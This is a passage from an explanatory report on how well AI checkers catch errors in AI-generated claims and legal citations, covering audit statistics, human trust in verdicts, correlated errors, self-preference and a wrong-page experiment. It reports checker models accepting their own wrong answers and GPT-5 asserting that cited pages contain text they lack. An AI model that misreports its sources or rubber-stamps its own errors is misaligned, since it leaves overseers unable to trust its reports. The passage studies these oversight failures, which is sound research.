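which is roughly 3/*k*. For 300 items, the limit is about 1%, because if 1% of the accepted items were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. The same formula gives the limit of about 6% for the 49 accepted chemistry records discussed earlier. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below his threshold of 0.85% takes 352 clean audits, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. A single error in a sample of 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

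These limits assume that the reviewers find every error in the sample. If they find only a third, which was about the best the physicians managed, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 3%. The result also applies only to the kind of item sampled, so a new generator or a new type of document needs a new audit.

A company may also want to know the error rate of all its output, including what the checker flags. The share of flagged items is a poor estimate. In the example, the checker flags 12.5% of the sentences although only 5% are unsupported. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct such an average with a small sample that people have labelled. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight *λ*:

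estimate = *λ* × (checker's average on the unlabelled items) + average over the labelled items of (human label − *λ* × checker's verdict)

Suppose the checker flags 12.5% of 10,000 unlabelled sentences. People label another 400 sentences, chosen at random, and find that 6% are unsupported. The checker flags 14% of the same 400, so it overstates their error rate by 8 percentage points. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 12.5 − 8 = 4.5%. This is lower than 6% because the checker flagged a larger share of the sample than of the other sentences, which suggests that the sample contained more errors than usual.

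The method is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the checker is biased, but a poor checker can make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method, which sets *λ* to 1, can do worse than the human labels alone when predictions are inaccurate. In the earlier example, where the checker has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.3 points with *λ* = 1, but only ±2.1 with the human labels alone (*λ* = 0). *PPI++* chooses *λ* from the data. A value of about 0.2 would be best here, giving an estimate of 5.7% with a margin of ±2.0, so this checker adds almost nothing to the 400 labels. A checker with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would reduce the margin to about ±1.2, the same improvement as tripling the number of labels.

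The method can also estimate the error rate among accepted items only, but it then needs the trust scores, because these items all have the same verdict and the verdict doesn't distinguish the ones more likely to be wrong. Either way, the result is an average and doesn't identify the wrong sentences.

### How people respond to citations and verdicts

Human review works only if people look at the evidence, and many do not. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. The study was small and the chatbots date from 2025, but researchers have similar habits. In the *GhostCite* survey, 41.5% of authors said they copied reference entries without checking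 them, and 17.3% of those asked said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

People may check evidence more often as they gain experience with a tool. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from a research assistant that answers questions with citations. The rate at which users clicked to see the supporting evidence rose by 27% between their first and fourth questions.

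*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that adding citations to answers increased people's trust in them, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

A checker's verdict can have a similar effect. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* by asking 162 people to judge values that a model had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the values were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only an explanation from a second AI system.

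| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Second AI's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the acceptance rates and the groups' overall accuracy. Overall accuracy was similar, at 81% to 86%, because the people who saw explanations also accepted nearly all of the correct answers. They were fast and just as confident as the others, but missed more than half of the errors. The experiment overstates the danger of an honest checker, because the team told participants that the second AI would check whether each answer was right but had instructed it to justify the answer. The experiment still shows that people will accept a wrong value if a second system argues for it and they can't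 see the source.

Marking suspicious sentences works better than arguing that an answer is right. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered questions about company documents using AI answers that sometimes contained errors, and they could always open the documents. They answered 78% of the questions correctly without highlights, 84% when suspicious sentences were highlighted in one colour, and 87.5% when different colours marked contradicted and unsupported sentences. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. The checker labelled 96.5% of the sentences correctly, which is unusually good. People were less accurate in a smaller follow-up test with deliberately wrong highlights.

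It is less clear what people do when a checker marks an answer as reliable. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. One took "very confident" to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had only a small effect on how participants rated an answer, and the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether people checked the answers.

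Lijo measured how much a reviewer checks, but used an AI reviewer in place of a person. The reviewer compared drafts, each containing nine figures, with company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per draft than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that experts had checked, warns that a "verified" label can stay in use after the checking has become cursory. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

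Making people more sceptical isn't enough to change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 NASA researchers and engineers an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer to evidence from papers. Their average trust in the model was 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 when they used an ordinary citation interface, but they kept about as much of an AI-written draft. Many said they had too little time to check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds that features that make checking easier have more reliable effects than other cues in an answer. This favours showing reviewers the relevant passage, as in the middle row of the table, and leaving the verdict to them.

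### Responsibility in court

Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whatever a checker reports. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Under federal rules, lawyers who sign a filing vouch that its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

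The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions on material fabricated by AI. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it had more than 2,000. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database mainly counts cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, so it omits fabrications that nobody noticed.

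Penalties range from warnings to large fines. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court fined a lawyer $17,200 and referred the lawyer to the bar. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* describes sanctions of more than $100,000 against a lawyer in Oregon. Using a professional product is no defence. Charlotin lists fines of $1,001 to $2,500 for lawyers who had used CoCounsel or LexisNexis tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. It also mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

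Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, matches each kind of mistake to a way of catching it. A free database lookup can show that a case was invented, and a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, can show that a court has overturned a real one. But checking whether a case supports the argument takes "a careful read", and spotting a concession that hurts the client takes a lawyer who knows the case.

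Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a free program that uses language models to check whether each cited case exists and supports the filing. Its developers tested it on 26 court filings with false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no recall or false positive rate, so lawyers can use the program to decide which citations to read first, but they have no basis for skipping the ones it accepts.

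## The case that models checking models share each other's errors

Having one model check another helps only if the checker can be right when the first model is wrong. Sceptics doubt that this happens often, because language models learn from much the same text. On this view, agreement between two models is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they fail on different items.

The argument applies most directly to checkers that judge claims from memory. A checker that reads the cited source may find text that contradicts a misconception it shares with the model it is checking. But two models can misread a passage in the same way, for example by accepting a claim about "most patients" when the source says "some". Evidence for the argument therefore has to cover shared errors in reading as well as in memory.

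### The false-agreement formula

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how false agreement between two models depends on each model's accuracy and on how much their errors overlap. When the models separately judge a set of false claims, the first accepts a share *p*₁ of the claims and the second accepts a share *p*₂. These shares are the models' error rates, and each equals 1 minus the model's recall.

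Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The average of *E*₁ is *p*₁, and its standard deviation is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)). The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − *p*₁*p*₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation *ρ*, and solving for FA gives

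FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the false agreement that would occur if the errors were independent. The second is the extra amount that occurs because the models tend to fail on the same claims. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%:

| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes |
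|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | none |

False agreement (FA) can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts no more than that. The last column is 1 − FA/5%. The models' accuracy is the same in every row, so a user can't tell from accuracy alone how much the second model adds.

By the same arithmetic, a checker may miss a larger share of a generator's errors than of errors in general. Suppose the generator is the better model, and it writes a false claim only if it would also accept that claim as a judge. Its errors then all come from the 5% of false claims that it accepts. The checker misses 10% of false claims in general, but at a correlation of 0.3 it misses 49% of these. If the weaker model generates and the better one checks, the checker misses 25% of the generator's errors, compared with 5% of false claims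 in general. Real generators also write claims that they would reject if asked, so the effect is probably smaller, but recall measured on a general set of errors can still overstate how many of a generator's errors a checker will catch.

The same limit applies to adding a second checker. In the earlier example, a checker with a recall of 60% missed 20 of 50 unsupported sentences. A second checker with the same recall would find 12 of those 20 if its errors were independent of the first's, but only about 8 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. However, independent errors also produce more false flags in total than correlated ones. Each checker wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported sentences, and together they wrongly flag about 180 if these errors are independent.

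### Shared wrong answers

The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice tests that models answer from memory. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, the pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

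Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as a key for marking the others. Each model used this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

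Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

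The team then had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for the judged models' accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). These results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

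If the trend continues, replacing both the generator and the checker with newer models would reduce errors but could increase the share that the checker misses. It is less clear how far these results apply to a checker that is given the source, since the models answered the multiple-choice questions from memory. Kim and colleagues did find strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well each résumé fitted a job description, having been given both texts, but such ratings are partly subjective.

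### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues also tested tasks that involve reading. In November 2026 they reported results for 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. Some of the claims were simple facts. Others required the model to decide whether one text follows from another, whether a passage answers a question with yes, or whether a film review is positive.

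Measuring false agreement normally requires someone to label the false claims. The team found a way to detect part of it without labels, by giving the models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. One pair consists of the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

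The test gives a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Those answers are consistent, so without labels they look just like correct ones. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true claim. The test detects 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

The models tended to answer "yes" too often, so they contradicted themselves more and the test looked better than it was. After the team adjusted the cut-offs to correct for this, the test found 78% of the false agreement on simple facts but only 30% to 45% on the three reading tasks. A company could run a similar test on a citation checker by asking whether a paper supports "the yield rose" and then whether it supports "the yield fell". The paper may support neither, but a checker that accepts both has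 made a mistake.

On the reading tasks, when two models accepted the same claim from a pair, that claim was typically false in 8% to 37% of cases, depending on the dataset and cut-off. On simple facts, the share was below 3%. The higher figures partly reflect the test design, which made half of the claims false. If two models both accept 13% of false claims and 80% of true ones, and half of all claims are false, then 14% of the claims they both accept are false. If only 5% of all claims are false, as in the earlier example, that share falls to 0.8%, so agreement is still useful evidence despite the shared errors.

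A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family, such as a Llama model to check a Qwen model. The team tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They used two kinds:

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
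|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on average activations | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Models from different families had less correlated errors, but their rate of false agreement was almost the same as for models from the same family. In the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement, so a moderate reduction in correlation removes about one percentage point, which a small difference in accuracy can cancel out. The rate varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A user therefore learns more by testing a particular pair on labelled examples than by checking whether the models come from different developers.

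At matched cut-offs, the models' written answers had a higher rate of false agreement than the probes (13.3% compared with 9.1%). Almost all of the difference came from the written answers' lower accuracy. Even if their errors had been independent, the written answers would have had a false agreement rate of 9.3%. The correlation between errors was about the same for written answers (0.25) as for probes (0.28).

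Gorbett and colleagues tested two models judging fixed claims, not one model checking another's writing. They note that errors may be more correlated when a model checks another's writing, because the text contains the false claims that the generator treated as plausible. Their models also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so the error rates are probably higher than those of the best current checkers.

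### Panels of judges

A developer whose checker shares some of the generator's errors may hope that a vote among several checkers will correct them. This hope rests on the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, and approaches certainty, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters' errors are independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on textual entailment, which is close to what a citation checker does. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, judged how one sentence relates to another. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

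effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five are equivalent to nearly 2, and adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. If the correlation fell to 0.2, nine judges would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other entailment datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But a user without labels wouldn't know which judge is best, so a panel may still be safer than picking one at random.

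All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. This fits Sanlier and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that agreement among four models is a weak sign of accuracy for difficult fields.

Choosing judges from different families again helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

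Kohli probably overstates the problem for ordinary citations. The dataset was designed to include many sentences that people interpret differently, and two thirds of the sample came from the items with medium or high disagreement. When the models reject the most common human label, they may share a defensible stricter reading rather than a mistake. But ambiguity can't explain the whole effect, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

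### Self-preference

A checker may share the most errors with a generator when both are the same model. Many studies report self-preference, a tendency of models to rate their own output higher than it deserves. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's high ratings of its own answers may be deserved.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can test, such as "no commas". They counted how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met. If a judge does this for 15% of the failed requirements in its own answers and 10% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

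On instructions about form, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tests, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio is based on few errors. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

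Question difficulty may also explain self-preference. A model's wrong answers come mostly from questions it finds hard, and it may judge any answer to those questions badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred this answer too. This control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that four earlier methods had measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

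This weakens the claim that models favour their own work, but it doesn't show that a model checks its own work well. A checker that can't answer a question will miss errors on it, whoever made them. Hiding the judges' own style would help if they recognized and favoured it, but if the questions are too hard for them, the user needs a model that can answer them, or evidence that makes them easier. The same ambiguity appears in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find.

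In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The team adjusted for how readily each judge accepts answers in general and how plausible each model's errors are. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 89% of its own. Part of the effect may again come from images that are hard for a particular model.

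When the checker answered the question afresh, without seeing the proposed answer, its new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. A narrower test worked better. The model identified a visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative, then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the correct ones. A similar way to check a citation would be to ask the checker what number the source gives, without showing it the claim.

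Shared errors also persist when a model revises its work using its own verdicts. In Jin and colleagues' test, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong after five rounds, and the checker accepted them. At most 6% had become correct.

The effect seems weaker when a correction is easy to verify. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as often as a model that had not written the draft. The difference of 5 percentage points could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of up to about 13 points. Results are mixed on whether longer reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that it reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues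 found little evidence of this with their control, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on instructions about form.

### Evidence that a different model helps

Some errors seem specific to one model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 16 times and looked for wrong answers that a model gave every time. These errors were no rarer in larger models, and checks that look for inconsistent answers were no better than chance at finding them. But Llama3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated in this way.

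The 9.6% is consistent with the 60% reported by Kim and colleagues. Their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which have many possible wrong answers. And a model that would never make a particular error itself may still accept it from another model.

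The team then trained a detector on the internal activations of both the model that had answered and a second model. For science answers by Qwen2.5-7B, choosing a second model from a different family helped a little, and choosing a larger one helped more. AUROC was 0.825 without a second model, 0.836 with a small Qwen model, 0.845 with a small Llama model, 0.869 with a large Qwen model and 0.879 with a large Llama model.

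Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide stronger evidence for using another family. They studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, from arithmetic to general knowledge, and measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the earlier example, 95% of all sentences and 97.7% of the accepted ones are supported, so the gain is 2.7 points. Gains were usually largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. They also fell as the two models' answers became more similar. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

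Another check by the same Qwen3 model added little, perhaps partly because newer models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

These results seem to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that using a checker from a different family hardly matters. But Lu and colleagues had models check answers written by other models, which is closer to what a citation checker does. When a model writes a wrong answer, it has accepted that answer as correct, and a checker from the same family is likely to accept it too. When the claims come from a fixed dataset, the errors don't come from either model, so the choice of family should matter less.

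### An experiment with 150 planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Reviewers saw only the finished document. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.006).

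In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed 65 errors, whereas two independent reviewers with the same recall would both have missed about 54. The formula for false agreement gives a correlation of 0.31. The second model found errors that the first had missed, even though their failures overlapped.

The experiment doesn't show that the gain came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may also be the better reviewer. It found as many errors on its own as the two Claude reviews did together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82 on the same documents, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.184). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper reviewer from another developer, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work.

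The results for tutorials suggest that capability isn't the whole explanation. All six arrangements with a different model, including those with Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a higher F1 on tutorials than any of the four with the same model. But the program that matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song did not check the matches by hand.

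The session records also have gaps. The 360 same-model reviews have no original model output, because the session that ran them copied the findings into files. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining same-model records are unverified. Three runs of the same kind of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses the best of these. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files on the computer, and there is no record of which folder it had access to. None of its comments mentioned the answer key, however.

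In a clearer test, several models would each write some of the documents and each review all of them, as Jin and colleagues did with medical images. Researchers would also keep the original output of every review.

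## Whether checkers test support or only recognise the topic

A checker can read the cited text and still judge the citation without testing the claim. If a sentence and the cited page are both about a drug's side effects, they share much of their vocabulary, and the checker may accept the citation for that reason alone. Such a checker would do well in any test that pairs claims with sources on unrelated subjects. But generators that search before they write usually cite something relevant. Their typical error is to cite a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim, and trust in sentence checkers depends mostly on how they handle this error.

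To show whether a checker tests support or only recognises the topic, a test has to keep the topic and remove the support. MiniCheck's training examples did this by leaving out one sentence that the document needed to support the claim. Legal citations allow the same test with real documents, because lawyers often cite an exact page of a court opinion. Changing the page number keeps the case, the parties and much of the vocabulary the same, but the new page usually doesn't support the claim.

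### The wrong-page experiment

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, started from 2,064 citations in court opinions and 442 in briefs, the documents in which lawyers argue a case. A language model had picked these out as citations that directly support a legal rule, as opposed to ones that record a case's history or give background. Verma then corrupted the citations in three ways:

- A different case replaced the cited one, usually on an unrelated subject.
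- Another case that the same opinion had cited earlier replaced it. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for this.
- The case stayed the same and only the page number changed. This was possible only where the original citation gave a page.

The checker received the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to say whether the citation was "on point" and explain why. If the citation gave the wrong page, the checker's input did not include the passage that supported the claim.

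Verma tested 13 models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They flagged 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case and 74% to 93% of citations to another case cited in the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they flagged 37% to 61% of citations in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests that a wrong page stands out more in briefs because they make narrower claims, but did not test this. The results for briefs are less precise because only 145 of their case citations gave a page, and about 100 of those remained after the selection. A recall of 82% therefore has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points.

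Ranking the models by recall alone would be misleading. The table shows results for eight of the configurations on court opinions, first with the standard instructions and then with stricter ones.

| Checker | Wrong pages flagged | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages flagged (strict) | Valid citations flagged (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
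| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 48.5% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

With the standard instructions, GPT-4o had the highest recall and Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest, but GPT-4o also flagged a third of the valid citations. Among 1,000 citations, 50 of them to a wrong page, GPT-4o would catch 30 errors and wrongly flag 332 valid citations, so 8% of its flags would be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 18 errors and wrongly flag 39 valid citations, so 32% of its flags would be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore be more useful to someone who has to read every flag, despite its lower recall.

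The false positive rate could be higher for valid citations to a single page. The rates given seem to cover all valid citations, and nearly two thirds of the case citations in the court opinions gave no page. For those, the checker could look for support anywhere in the case.

### Claims to have found text that isn't there

To find out why models accepted wrong pages, Verma read GPT-5's explanations for its mistakes. In one example, a court opinion quotes an earlier decision about Donald Trump's casinos on the need to analyse statements in context. The correct page is 364, but the corrupted citation gave 371, which is about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, with the explanation that the case "explicitly says" that context matters. About two thirds of its explanations for such mistakes also claimed that the cited page contained something it did not, so a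 lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

Some of this text may have come from the model's memory. In one example, the citation was to *SEC v. Chenery*, a well-known Supreme Court case, and GPT-5 quoted words about "artistic refinement" as part of the cited page. The words are on a different page of the opinion. If they came from memory, GPT-5 was checking the claim against its memory of the case instead of the text it was given. Obscure documents would then produce fewer errors of this kind.

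Many of the mistakes could have been avoided without any legal judgement. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quotation was not on the cited page. A program that searches for the quoted words would have flagged nearly all of these, which supports using code to check whatever it can. In the other 8%, the quotation was on the supposedly wrong page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of them.

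### Stricter instructions and longer reasoning

The standard instructions were partly to blame, because the model had to judge whether the text "explicitly or implicitly" supported the claim, which invites a generous reading. Under the stricter version, which Verma calls the page-grounded prompt, the model must confirm that any quoted words appear in the text, judge the cited page rather than the case in general, and distinguish text on the same topic from text that supports the specific claim. This prompt also includes an example of a wrong page from the right case.

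Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, by 10 to 28 points on court opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. GPT-5's recall rose by 10.5 points even on examples without quotations, so matching quotations doesn't explain the whole gain. False positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more suspicious of all citations rather than more selective.

The effect of a stricter prompt varies by model. With one, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about a third more wrong pages but raised three times as many false alarms. If 5% of citations were wrong, the share of its flags that were right would fall from 21% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 41% more wrong pages with only a quarter more false alarms, and its share of correct flags would rise from 32% to 35%. On briefs, its recall rose from 54% to 77%, while its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.1%. A developer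 can't know whether a stricter prompt will catch enough additional errors to justify the extra false alarms without testing it on the model in question.

With longer reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 48.5%, and 82% in briefs, up from 64%. False positives fell slightly in both. Reasoning may help less with scientific papers. In a test on 1,453 citations, Liu and colleagues found that it raised macro F1 by an average of 13.0 points when models had to name the type of error, but by only 1.4 points when the categories were merged into correct and incorrect. Reasoning helped most with errors that take an understanding of meaning to detect, but these remained the hardest for all models.

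### How far to trust the labels

The experiment counts a citation as wrong if its page number was changed, but an opinion may state the same rule on several pages. To test this assumption, Verma asked three legal analysts to judge 23 citations from each collection without knowing which were corrupted. On average, their answers matched the expected labels for 88% of citations in court opinions and 84% in briefs. For the analyst with the lowest agreement, the figures were 77% and 70%.

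The analysts' review is a weak check on the wrong-page examples. All three analysts judged only ten citations in each collection, and seven of the ten from court opinions had a wrong page. The paper places seven of the ten from briefs in the middle grade of corruption, but says elsewhere that this grade does not exist for briefs. The analysts also saw the entire cited case, while the models saw one page. If the analysts could see the right page, it is unclear whether they were judging the page or the case.

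However, wrong labels can't explain the main result. If 12% of the supposedly wrong pages do support their claims, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning flags those at its usual false positive rate of 13%, its recall on the real errors would be about 66% instead of 60%. Far more of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the gap between that and the 99.8% the same model reached on unrelated cases.

Verma also built sets of fewer than 40 examples each, in which the cited case was replaced with one that it discusses and either criticises or finds inapplicable. With the standard instructions, every model flagged at least 67% of these swaps and did better on them than on wrong pages in court opinions, although Verma writes that such swaps may be even harder to detect than wrong pages.

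### Checkers that fetch the source themselves
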